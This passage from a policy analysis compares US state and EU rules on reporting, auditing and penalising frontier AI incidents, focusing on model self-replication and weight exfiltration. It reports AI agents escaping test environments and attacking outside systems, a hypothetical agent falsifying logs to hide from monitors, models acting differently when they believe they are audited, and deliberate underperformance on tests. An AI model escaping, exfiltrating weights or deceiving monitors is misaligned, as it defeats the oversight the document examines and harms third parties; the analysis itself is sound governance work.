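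New York's original text did not require actual harm for an incident to be reportable. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, developers would have had to report events suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as autonomous behaviour that no user had requested or unauthorised access to the weights. The legislature replaced this definition with California's.

| Case | California, New York and Illinois | New York's original text | EU Code |
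|---|---|---|---|
| Agent leaves its test environment | Only with deception that materially increases catastrophic risk | Probably | Probably not, unless it broke into another system |
| Model copies its weights to an outside server | Only with such deception, or once somebody is hurt | Probably | Yes, within five days |
| Near miss found months later | Only with such deception | Probably | Probably not |

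In the first case, the duty to report depends on whether the agent deceived anyone. Going through a gap in a network filter isn't deception. If the agent also falsified its logs to hide this from the monitoring system, the developer might have to report it, but only if the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The developer makes that judgement itself, when it has good reasons to prefer a reassuring answer.

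The second case shows the most serious gap. The American definition's wording on exfiltration is broad enough to include a model that takes its own weights, but the exfiltration counts only if it results in death or injury. The developer may therefore have no duty to tell the authorities that the server exists while they could still find it and switch it off. Once a patient has died because a hospital network failed, the developer must report within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The imminent-danger rule doesn't help, because it shortens the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident but doesn't widen the definition of one.

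The Code lists exfiltration of model weights separately and does not require any injury. This explicit mention of weights would make it hard for a signatory to object that the AI Act defines serious incidents by the harm they lead to.

The five-month delay makes little difference in the third case, because every deadline in the table runs from when the company learns of the event. It could still report on time in August. But the event doesn't count as exfiltration, because the transfer failed, or as deception, because the attempt was made in full view of the monitors. The deadlines also don't require a developer to read its logs, so a company that checks them less will find fewer events to report.

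A near miss can be the most valuable kind of incident to report. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and barely missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for passing the warning to other airlines. Similarly, if a model nearly sent out its weights because of a flaw in widely used software, its developer would know about a danger that other developers might not hear of without a reporting system.

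### What the first year showed

California's AI safety law, SB 53, faced its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The law did not cover the attack, and its sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, called this a mistake (Pho 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener had also written the stronger bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024.

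OpenAI agreed that the law was too weak, and in August it asked California to amend SB 53 "to expand safeguards" (quoted in Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed SB 53 before it passed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Its change of position is decent evidence that the law has a gap, since a wider law would apply to OpenAI's own incidents.

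There are no official figures yet on how many reports California has received. The state's Office of Emergency Services must produce annual summaries from January 2027, and New York and Illinois must start by 2028 and 2029 respectively. These summaries will tell outsiders little about individual cases. Johnson (2025), a reporter at the news site CalMatters, pointed out that California will anonymise its summary, so the public won't know which models were involved. The public has learned about the incidents of 2026 largely from companies' announcements and from outside investigators such as METR.

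The fullest study so far is *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), which a team led by Scott Singer wrote for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It describes SB 53 as a way of producing evidence, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, and public bodies check their claims. The study notes that in the law's first year models exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation, and it predicts that such incidents will become more frequent. It calls the law a critical first step, but says California still has to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The writers are well informed but not wholly detached. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

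*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, compares the three laws and reaches a similar view, though it is more wary of regulation. Bailey considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is a good argument for letting developers write their own safety policies, but a weaker defence of the reporting rules, because a fixed definition of an incident is itself a detailed rule, and this one was out of date within seven months.

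SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not the definition of "critical safety incident". New York and Illinois avoid this problem by having their agencies recommend changes to any part of their laws.

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California on Frontier AI*, consider the convergence of the first two laws more important than their differences. Developers certainly benefit from one set of definitions, but convergence has also spread California's gap to two more states. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. If legislators there borrow the same text, they should at least remove the injury requirement for exfiltrated weights.

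### Silence, overload and fear of liability

A wider definition would achieve little if companies didn't report incidents. A report can bring an inspection, bad publicity and lawsuits, while an unreported near miss usually has no consequences for the company. Employees are a partial safeguard, but SB 53's whistleblower rules protect only those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments. A network engineer who notices a strange data transfer may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. That law protects people who report violations, and a company doesn't violate SB 53 by failing to report harmless exfiltration.

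The whistleblower chapter defines an incident more broadly than the reporting chapter does. Its definition includes exfiltration that damages only property, and it covers models below the compute threshold. That definition helps determine which employees are protected, but it doesn't change what their employer must report. California could close part of the gap by using the broader wording in both chapters.

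US aviation uses a confidential reporting system to reduce the fear of punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set it up after the TWA crash and had NASA run it from 1976, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. NASA removes names before it adds a report to its database. If a pilot who broke a rule by accident files a report within ten days, the FAA will normally waive the penalty. Crimes, accidents and deliberate violations are not protected.

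An AI law could offer the same bargain. A developer that promptly reported an accidental containment failure would not be fined for it, but hiding one would bring a heavy fine. This protection should not cover a company that ignored its own safety policy or kept reporting the same fault without fixing it.

Removing names from incident reports would protect AI developers less than it protects pilots. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so anyone in the industry could guess which one runs a thousand agents on a cyber benchmark. The law therefore has to keep reports confidential by limiting who can read them in full. All three states do this by exempting incident reports from their public-records laws.

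That exemption doesn't keep a report out of court. OpenAI already faces a class action over Hugging Face, and lawyers at any developer will worry that a report could be used as evidence against the company. American law offers a precedent here too, since it bars National Transportation Safety Board accident reports as evidence in suits for damages. A legislature could protect AI incident reports in the same way. Victims would lose a convenient summary, but they could still use the company's logs to prove their case.

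Too many reports could also overwhelm the authority that receives them. If a developer runs a million agent tasks a day and one in 10,000 sets off an alarm, a duty to report every alarm would produce 100 reports a day from that company alone. The authority could ask for immediate notice of a short list of events, such as model weights leaving the company, an agent entering somebody else's system or a failed shutdown. Developers could report lesser alarms in a monthly table of counts and causes. NASA's analysts sort reports in a similar way, reading them for urgent hazards first and sending out alerts before they do slower research.

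The companies with the most incidents to report also have the most staff and computing power, and their own monitoring systems already produce most of the data. Some developers will still say that even these reporting requirements are too much, and they may be right about a small company with a weak model.

### Passing the warning on

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. It must "strongly consider" trade secrets and security before sending a report. The law doesn't require the office to share reports with anyone, and its list of recipients includes no foreign government. New York's office may share reports with "other governmental entities", which might be broad enough to include foreign governments.

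This is a weakness under international law. Article 17 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles requires a state to notify other states likely to be affected by an emergency, and to do so without delay and by the fastest means it has. The articles apply to AI only by analogy, but Albania's failure in 1946 was also a failure to warn. International law generally treats the acts of a regional government as acts of the state, so an injured country could argue that the United States knew whatever California's government knew. If California received a report and did not pass it on while copies spread through a foreign hospital network, the report would then be evidence against the United States.

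Federal rules could replace the state channel in future. All three laws let a developer comply by meeting equivalent or stricter federal reporting requirements that state officials have designated, though New York would still receive a copy of each report. This is sensible because a national government is better placed than a state agency to contact a foreign ministry at short notice. But the federal government has no general reporting requirements for AI incidents, and it has opposed state laws on frontier AI.

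A government could fix most of this with a modest rule. Within hours of receiving a report of escaped weights, the office that handles such reports would send the affected country the model's digital fingerprint, the suspected location of the copies and a contact at the developer. It could leave out the security flaw and the company's trade secrets, which a foreign authority doesn't need in order to find and suspend a server.

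## Inspection, audit and penalties

An office that receives a report of escaped weights must be able to investigate it and make the company act. In Pulp Mills, the ICJ asked for vigilance in enforcement, and ITLOS expects a flag state to investigate complaints and punish offenders. Few governments have given anyone comparable powers over AI developers. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best testers but no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

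### What an authority must be able to do

Suppose a developer reports one night that a model may be copying its weights to an outside server. The official on duty needs to be able to see the network logs immediately and order a halt if the transfer is still running. Over the next few days, inspectors should be able to visit the site, interview the engineers and test whether the model can do it again. If the developer broke a rule, the authority also needs to be able to impose a penalty large enough to matter to the developer.

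To act at night, an authority mostly needs enough staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one desk staffed at all times takes about five people working 35 hours each, not counting holiday cover. A small authority could share the desk with a national cybersecurity centre that already works through the night.

Obtaining documents on demand can take months. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI on 30 September 2026, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). That was 11 weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. In November, the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleged that OpenAI had supplied little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A company spokesman quoted in Boone's *California sues OpenAI,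 seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) says OpenAI has engaged constructively with the office. A law could prevent much of this dispute by listing the records a developer must keep, such as test results and agents' logs, and letting inspectors read them on the spot.

Testers also need a generous budget. In July the AI Security Institute warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", as MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports. This matters particularly for replication, because a copy running on hijacked machines pays nothing for computation and can keep trying after a tester would have stopped. A tester who spends only $1,000 on computation may therefore wrongly conclude that a model can't break into a server.

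### Public testers and supervisors

| Body | Power over developers | Staff and money |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | None; it tests models by agreement | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; it tests models by agreement | Up to $10 million from Congress for 2026 |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Receives incident reports; the attorney general must sue for penalties | General emergency agency with many other tasks |
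| New York Department of Financial Services | Will receive reports from January 2027 and can make rules | New office that can charge large developers for its costs |
| EU AI Office | Can enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models | AI safety unit of about 40; a scientific panel of 60 advises it |

DSIT, the British ministry that runs the AI Security Institute, reports that it has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and has access agreements with the major frontier developers. The EU figures come from the New York Times, as summarised in *AI: Governments Frozen in the AI Headlights* (Parekh, 2026).

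Britain's AI testing institute passes its findings to the companies. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a team that got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and quotes a tester who says companies try to fix such problems and report back. This works well while companies want the help, but the institute could not stop a developer from withholding its next model or giving it internet access against the testers' advice. Britain has a frontier developer to regulate, since Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and good tests alone would not show that Britain enforces any rules.

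The American federal centre has the same weakness and much less money. A draft bill, the Great American AI Act, would let the centre license private auditors, read their findings and refer violations to the attorney general, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Parekh reports that the bill has stalled along with dozens of others.

California has divided enforcement between an office that reads reports and an attorney general who can go to court. This arrangement is reasonable for punishing a company months later but poor for stopping a transfer in progress, because neither office can order a halt without a judge.

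### How outside audits work

A government short of staff can require developers to hire auditors, which the signatories of the White House accord have voluntarily promised to do. Illinois has the most detailed American scheme. The Assembly committee explains that the auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit and must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, along with any departures and the reasons for them. The auditor also assesses internal controls and discloses any conflicts of interest. State officials can read the report, and the public gets a summary.

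California considered a similar duty for SB 53, but legislators removed it before the law passed. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warned that without outside verification, officials might enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. In February 2026, a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, and the company denied it, as Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reported. Outsiders could only compare published documents, while an auditor with access to the company's records could have checked the claim.

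California has since passed two laws on auditors. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 requires officials to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors with standards for independence. But the SB 813 scheme is voluntary, as the bill's sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, acknowledges in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Frontier developers will therefore not have to hire the certified auditors.

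The Carnegie Endowment's November study goes further, recommending a "trust but verify" approach, taken from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in which public bodies check companies' claims. Ziosi and colleagues want California to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and to decide early how detailed a company's safety policy must be. This detail matters for audits because an auditor can check a named test but not a vague promise.

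### What auditors can see and who pays them

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, thinks access to staff matters most. He told Krywko that an auditor with a million documents may get no more done than one with none (*Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*). An engineer can, for example, explain in ten minutes which of 4,000 log files records a failed shutdown.

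Auditors who work and socialise with a company's engineers may find it hard to criticise them. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Rotating the auditors would help reduce that risk.

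Anthropic would also keep the right to redact sensitive material from what the evaluators publish, but not merely because a finding was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks this right defeats the purpose. The objection is too strong for public reports, because a full account of a company's defences would help thieves. But it is right about reports to the authority, which should always be complete.

A model may also behave differently for an auditor. In August, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that frontier models adapted to whoever they believed they were talking to, and gave more cautious answers to employees of AI companies. The differences were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised someone, so auditors will find this harder to spot. Auditors should therefore also read logs of ordinary work the model did when no auditor was present.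 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, cautions that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen, so auditors still need tests designed to provoke dangerous behaviour.

Developers usually pay for audits, sometimes in kind. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on Senator Jerry McNerney's website. The investigators used a model from the same family as the attackers. Their findings were embarrassing for OpenAI, which suggests that the free credits did not secure a favourable report. However, an auditor that will need similar support the following year has a reason to soften its criticism.

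The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from pollution control in India. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. In half of the 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had other auditors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less.

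An AI authority could copy all three changes, with developers paying into the fund. Repeating the measurements would help less than it does for chimney smoke, which has a standard test. Krywko reports that no standard exists for a rigorous AI audit. If one auditor gave a model more time than another did, they might disagree about whether it can replicate, even if both were honest. A standard replication test, with a fixed budget and a set of defended servers, would make their results comparable.

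### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, Bonta filed suit in San Francisco against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company through which OpenAI does business. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, broke its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The Attorney General's Office says that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. According to the office, OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. Xinhua reports that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 cases, although it had publicly disclosed only 27.

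Bonta relies on two general laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and he uses it to challenge OpenAI's safety assurances. Public nuisance law protects rights that a whole community shares, and Bonta argues that careless testing endangers anyone whose computer is connected to the internet. These broad laws can cover conduct that SB 53 missed, but they give developers little guidance beforehand, since neither specifies how to isolate a test network.

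The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, repayment of improperly obtained money and the surrender of any profits from the violations. OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. The suit may single OpenAI out, but that does not rebut the claim that OpenAI misled people. The court has not yet ruled on any of this.

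The case would both help and hurt the United States in an international dispute. It shows that an American authority will act against a powerful developer. But the Attorney General's Office also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked foreign government databases of sensitive health information, and it calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". If one of those governments brought a complaint, it could quote California's lawyers and ask why no public inspector had foreseen the attack.

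### Whether lawsuits and fines count as prevention

Of the remedies California has requested, a court order would do the most to prevent another incident, because it could change how OpenAI tests its next model. But it would bind only OpenAI, and the case may take years unless the judge grants an early injunction. Bonta filed the case four months after an attack that lasted two and a half days.

Fines can prevent harm only if companies fear them. SB 53 caps them at $1 million per violation. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, roughly the rate OpenAI had reached by the end of 2025, earns that in less than half an hour:

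$1 million ÷ $20 billion × 8,760 hours a year ≈ 0.44 hours, or 26 minutes

The EU's maximum fine for general-purpose models, normally 3% of worldwide turnover, would be $600 million for the same company. In the California suit, penalties for 80 violations by each of the two defendants would total only $400,000, but the judge could count violations differently. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, after the trial judge had counted each misleading communication as a separate violation.

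A company also considers how likely it is to get caught. If a violation has a one in 100 chance of leading to a $600 million fine, the expected cost is $6 million, which may be less than the cost of obeying the law. If inspections raised the chance to one in ten, the expected cost would be $60 million with the same maximum fine.

Making a developer surrender its profits would in principle meet the ITLOS requirement that penalties take away an offender's gains. But a developer that skips precautions mainly gains time, and a court would struggle to put a monetary value on that.

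Lawsuits and fines therefore count as prevention when inspectors make them likely, and they also answer the question about punishment. But they are a poor substitute for supervision before an escape, because a company may be unable to pay for the damage and a judgment would not remove copies from machines that nobody has found.

### Whether a government can match the companies' expertise

Officials will probably never know as much about a frontier model as the engineers who built it. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and the companies can outbid almost any government for those people. An inspector who doesn't understand a developer's answers might approve a dangerous system and give everyone false confidence.

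A government can nonetheless recruit well, as Britain has. According to the AI Security Institute, its chief technology officer previously led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Its interim director was the chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency. Most governments couldn't assemble such a team, but they could borrow people from companies and universities for a year or two. Those people should not inspect their own employer and should wait before joining a company they have inspected.

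Several governments could also share a testing body, since a replication test on the same model should give much the same result in any country. Each government would keep the power to demand records and order a halt. Developers would have to trust the shared laboratory with their models, but that is easier than trusting a separate laboratory for each government.

An authority would need less expertise if the developer bore the burden of proof. In medicine, the drug company runs the trials and the regulator checks the evidence for flaws. Amodei wants a similar system for frontier models, based on aviation safety, with compulsory outside testing and a power to block release. Under such a rule, a developer that couldn't show that its test network was closed would have to keep the model off it. OpenAI's safety case in September only assumed that the network was closed, and an official who had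 never trained a model could have asked for proof.

The authority would still need some testers of its own, because a developer chooses which evidence to submit. If a company tested ten times whether a model could replicate itself and reported only the run in which it failed, a small team could discover the omission by repeating the test.

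## The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice as a benchmark

The European Union's AI Act combines more of these measures than any other law covered so far. Developers of the most capable models must test them, secure their weights and report serious incidents, and since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine those that don't. The Act also mentions self-replication. A government checking whether its own rules are adequate could start by comparing them with the EU's, as long as it also looks at what the EU leaves out.

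### Which models the Act covers

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's official consolidated text, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also add a model below that threshold if it considers the model equally capable or influential, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

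A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will (Hannes Snellman's *Art. 52 AI Act*). The developer of the 500-billion-parameter model in the licensing example would know from its own plans that it will meet the condition, so the notice could be due before training began. The developer may then argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but it has to show this from the model's capabilities (Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025)).

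The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, published by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, gives the text of the four duties that follow:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from the model's development
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay
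- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity

Article 55 doesn't mention replication, but the European Commission's *Recital 110* lists models "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating'" among the risks that deserve attention. Recitals guide how an EU law is interpreted but don't create duties. Even so, this one would make it hard for a developer to argue that replication is too speculative to count as a systemic risk.

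### How the Code turns the duties into steps

Article 55 leaves open how much testing or security is enough. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives developers a detailed answer. Thirteen independent experts drafted it, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part that covers systemic risk. A developer that signs it must adopt a written safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release.

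The developer first identifies risks, and must always consider weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The chapter defines loss of control as humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and lists self-replication as a possible cause. The developer then writes scenarios. In one possible scenario for the 500-billion-parameter model, an agent finds a cloud password during a coding task and rents a server for its own weights.

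Next, the developer estimates how probable and how serious each scenario is. It collects outside evidence, such as the replication tests by Air and colleagues, and runs its own tests. The testers need access to a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible, because a model that refuses to copy itself may still be able to. They should also guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests. Independent testers must normally take part too, though a developer may go without them if it searched early and found no one qualified.

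The developer decides whether a risk is acceptable by setting measurable levels of capability, at least one of which the model hasn't reached, and allowing a safety margin. It may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if it judges the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The chapter's examples of safeguards include filtering the model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse dangerous requests and letting only trusted users try it at first. The developer may choose others, but its safeguards must withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

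Security for the weights must withstand insiders and a group of about ten professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. This closely resembles SL3 on RAND's scale, which is the natural minimum for preventing replication. The developer must also keep a register of every device that stores the weights and set up alerts for copying to unapproved devices. These duties end once the developer publishes the weights, and they don't apply to a model less capable than one already available for download. The chapter also doesn't specifically require a tested way to halt every running copy, the safeguard that failed at OpenAI in September.

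By the time the model goes on the market, the developer must give a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report explains why the risks are acceptable and what would undermine that conclusion. It includes all relevant test results, with at least five random samples from each test so that officials can read what the model did. The full report may arrive up to 15 business days late if the developer sends an interim version and the AI Office considers the developer to be acting in good faith. The developer may also have to update the report after a near miss if it casts serious doubt on the developer's reasoning. The AI Office might therefore learn of a failed escape that the developer didn't have to report as an incident.

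| Where replication appears in the chapter | What the text covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Risks that every signatory must assess | Loss of control, with self-replication as a possible cause | Test for it and set a level of acceptable risk |
| List of dangerous capabilities | Ability to self-replicate or self-improve | Consider it when looking for further risks |
| Definition of insider threats | AI models as well as disloyal staff | Plan security against the model itself |
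| Security measures against insiders | Self-exfiltration and sabotage by models | Use sandboxes, such as virtual machines, or something equally effective |
| Incident reporting | Self-exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach | Report it within days |

### Who has signed, and what the others must do

Developers can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must obey Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, decided that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance (Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*). The Commission concentrates on checking whether signatories follow the Code, according to its *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission "alternative adequate means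 of compliance". A company that withdrew its signature would lose a convenient way to show compliance but keep all its duties, whereas a company that left the White House accord would have no remaining duties under it.

Euronews (2025) counted 26 early signatories of the Code. The list in the European Commission's *GPAI code of practice* includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first to sign. Alibaba and Z.ai, which developed the Qwen and GLM models used in replication tests, are not on the Commission's list. If their models fall under Article 55, each company has to persuade the AI Office that its own methods are good enough.

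### Fines, dates and the amendments of 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order corrections or impose fines until a year later, as Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, explains. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026)). The fixed amount is therefore the limit for any company with a turnover below €500 million:

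€15 million ÷ 0.03 = €500 million

The Commission can also demand documents, test a model, require safeguards and have a model taken off the market.

A few days before these powers began, the EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744, which is dated 8 July and was published on 24 July (Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026)). Its best-known change delays the rules for high-risk uses to 2 December 2027 and those for high-risk systems inside regulated products to 2 August 2028 (Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026)). The delay doesn't affect the rules on frontier models. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted during the negotiations that it would not directly affect the Commission's powers over model developers. The amendment also left the wording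 of Article 51 unchanged.

Another amendment slightly strengthens the defence against replication. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* reports that the AI Office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. An agent is a system built on a model, so if an agent built on its developer's own model escapes, the same officials can examine both.

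### Binding duties with limits set by developers

Article 55 is binding law, unlike the Seoul commitments and the White House accord. Its practical requirements are less certain, because each developer decides how much risk is acceptable.

One developer might treat a model as too dangerous once it can install a copy of itself on a defended server. A competitor might set its limit at a model that can keep 1,000 copies running for a month despite attempts to remove them. Both limits are measurable, and either could satisfy the chapter's formal requirements as long as the developer's model has not reached it. But the competitor could release a model that can already escape.

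The chapter offers some protection against this by requiring a developer to justify its limits to the AI Office, including how it allowed for weak tests and failed safeguards. If the justification is poor, the Commission can use its powers under the Act to demand more. This is an advantage over a law that only makes companies follow their own policies, but it depends on officials noticing the problem and being willing to argue with the company's engineers, and a published minimum for replication would be simpler.

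### Operators and models outside the rules

It is more doubtful whether the regime covers all relevant operators. The Code's safety chapter applies only to developers of systemic-risk models, and no EU rule requires cloud providers to identify everyone who rents a server. The strictest duties also don't apply to small models such as Qwen3.6-27B unless their capabilities bring them under Article 51.

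Models that a company uses only internally are harder to classify. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide from an association of privacy professionals, the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market and excludes those used for research and development before they reach it. Yet according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act covers some internal uses, such as processes that are essential to a service for customers or that affect people's rights in the EU. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that the Act's exception for purely internal processes does not apply to systemic-risk models.

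These statements leave room for dispute. A developer might keep its strongest model off the market and use it only to write code for the next one. The developer could call this research, while the Commission could answer that the work is essential to the products the developer sells. If the developer plans to sell the model, its position is weaker, because Article 55 includes risks from development and the Code covers a model's whole lifecycle. But a developer that never intends to sell its model has a fair argument that the Act doesn't apply, even if thousands of its agents have internet access.

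This gap is serious under international law because a state's duty of prevention depends on what happens on its territory, whether or not anyone sells a product. If a French laboratory's private research model escaped and shut down a hospital in Morocco, France could not defend itself by citing a law that didn't cover the laboratory.

The rules cover foreign developers that sell in the EU, even those without an office there. These developers must appoint an authorised representative in the EU whom officials can contact, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). Collecting a fine from a company with no European assets would be difficult, and the Commission's strongest threat would be to keep its model off the market. A developer with no European customers could ignore that threat. This gap is mainly a failing of the developer's home state,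 since the EU can't inspect a data centre on another continent.

### Assessment without approval

The EU rules meet the requirement for prior assessment when a model is intended for the market. The developer must complete a full assessment before release. It must also run lighter tests during training, at points it chooses in advance, such as after a certain amount of computation or when the model gains access to new tools.

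Letting developers choose when to test creates a risk of autonomous replication. A careful company would test a model before first connecting it to the internet. Another might test after every 10²⁵ operations and connect the model between two tests. Both would have a testing schedule to show the AI Office, but the second company's model could copy itself to outside computers before anyone had tested whether it was able to.

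The developer also doesn't have to wait for permission. The Commission may evaluate a model before release (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*), but if the Commission does nothing, the developer can proceed. Under the Code, the report may reach officials on the day of release or later. The regime therefore falls short of the prior authorisation in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, though this matters less under the six questions, which require only a prior assessment. But officials who receive a report after the developer has published the weights are too late to prevent a mistake.

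### Monitoring, penalties and updates

The AI Office has the legal powers to monitor developers, but it may not have enough people to use them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement was about to begin, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter wanted 100 people in the AI safety unit, assuming that only five to 15 companies would be subject to the rules. With 15 companies, a staff of 36 would mean fewer than three people for each, and fewer on duty at any one time if they also had to cover nights and weekends.

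The attack on Hugging Face was the year's best-known loss of control. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to 第一财经's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI had signed the Code, whose reporting duty covers serious cyberattacks, but it might have replied that its agents were still in testing. The Commission also could not punish a late report until August.

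Supervision has since become more active. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. According to the European Commission, the office still prefers to start with compliance dialogues, in which officials and developers discuss problems before any formal step. These suit a disagreement over test methods, but would be far too slow if a model's weights were already leaving the developer's servers. The EU therefore meets the standard for monitoring powers, but whether it meets the standard for monitoring in practice is still doubtful.

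The EU does better than California on punishment, and its maximum fine is large enough to worry an established company that expects inspections. Its penalties work less well against a new laboratory with rich investors and no sales. If such a laboratory spent €1 billion on a model, the largest possible fine would be €15 million, or 1.5% of the project's cost, and withdrawal from the market would mean little to a company with nothing on sale. The Act's penalties are adequate for most current frontier developers, but with a company like this it would be hard to meet the ITLOS requirement that penalties take away an offender's gains.

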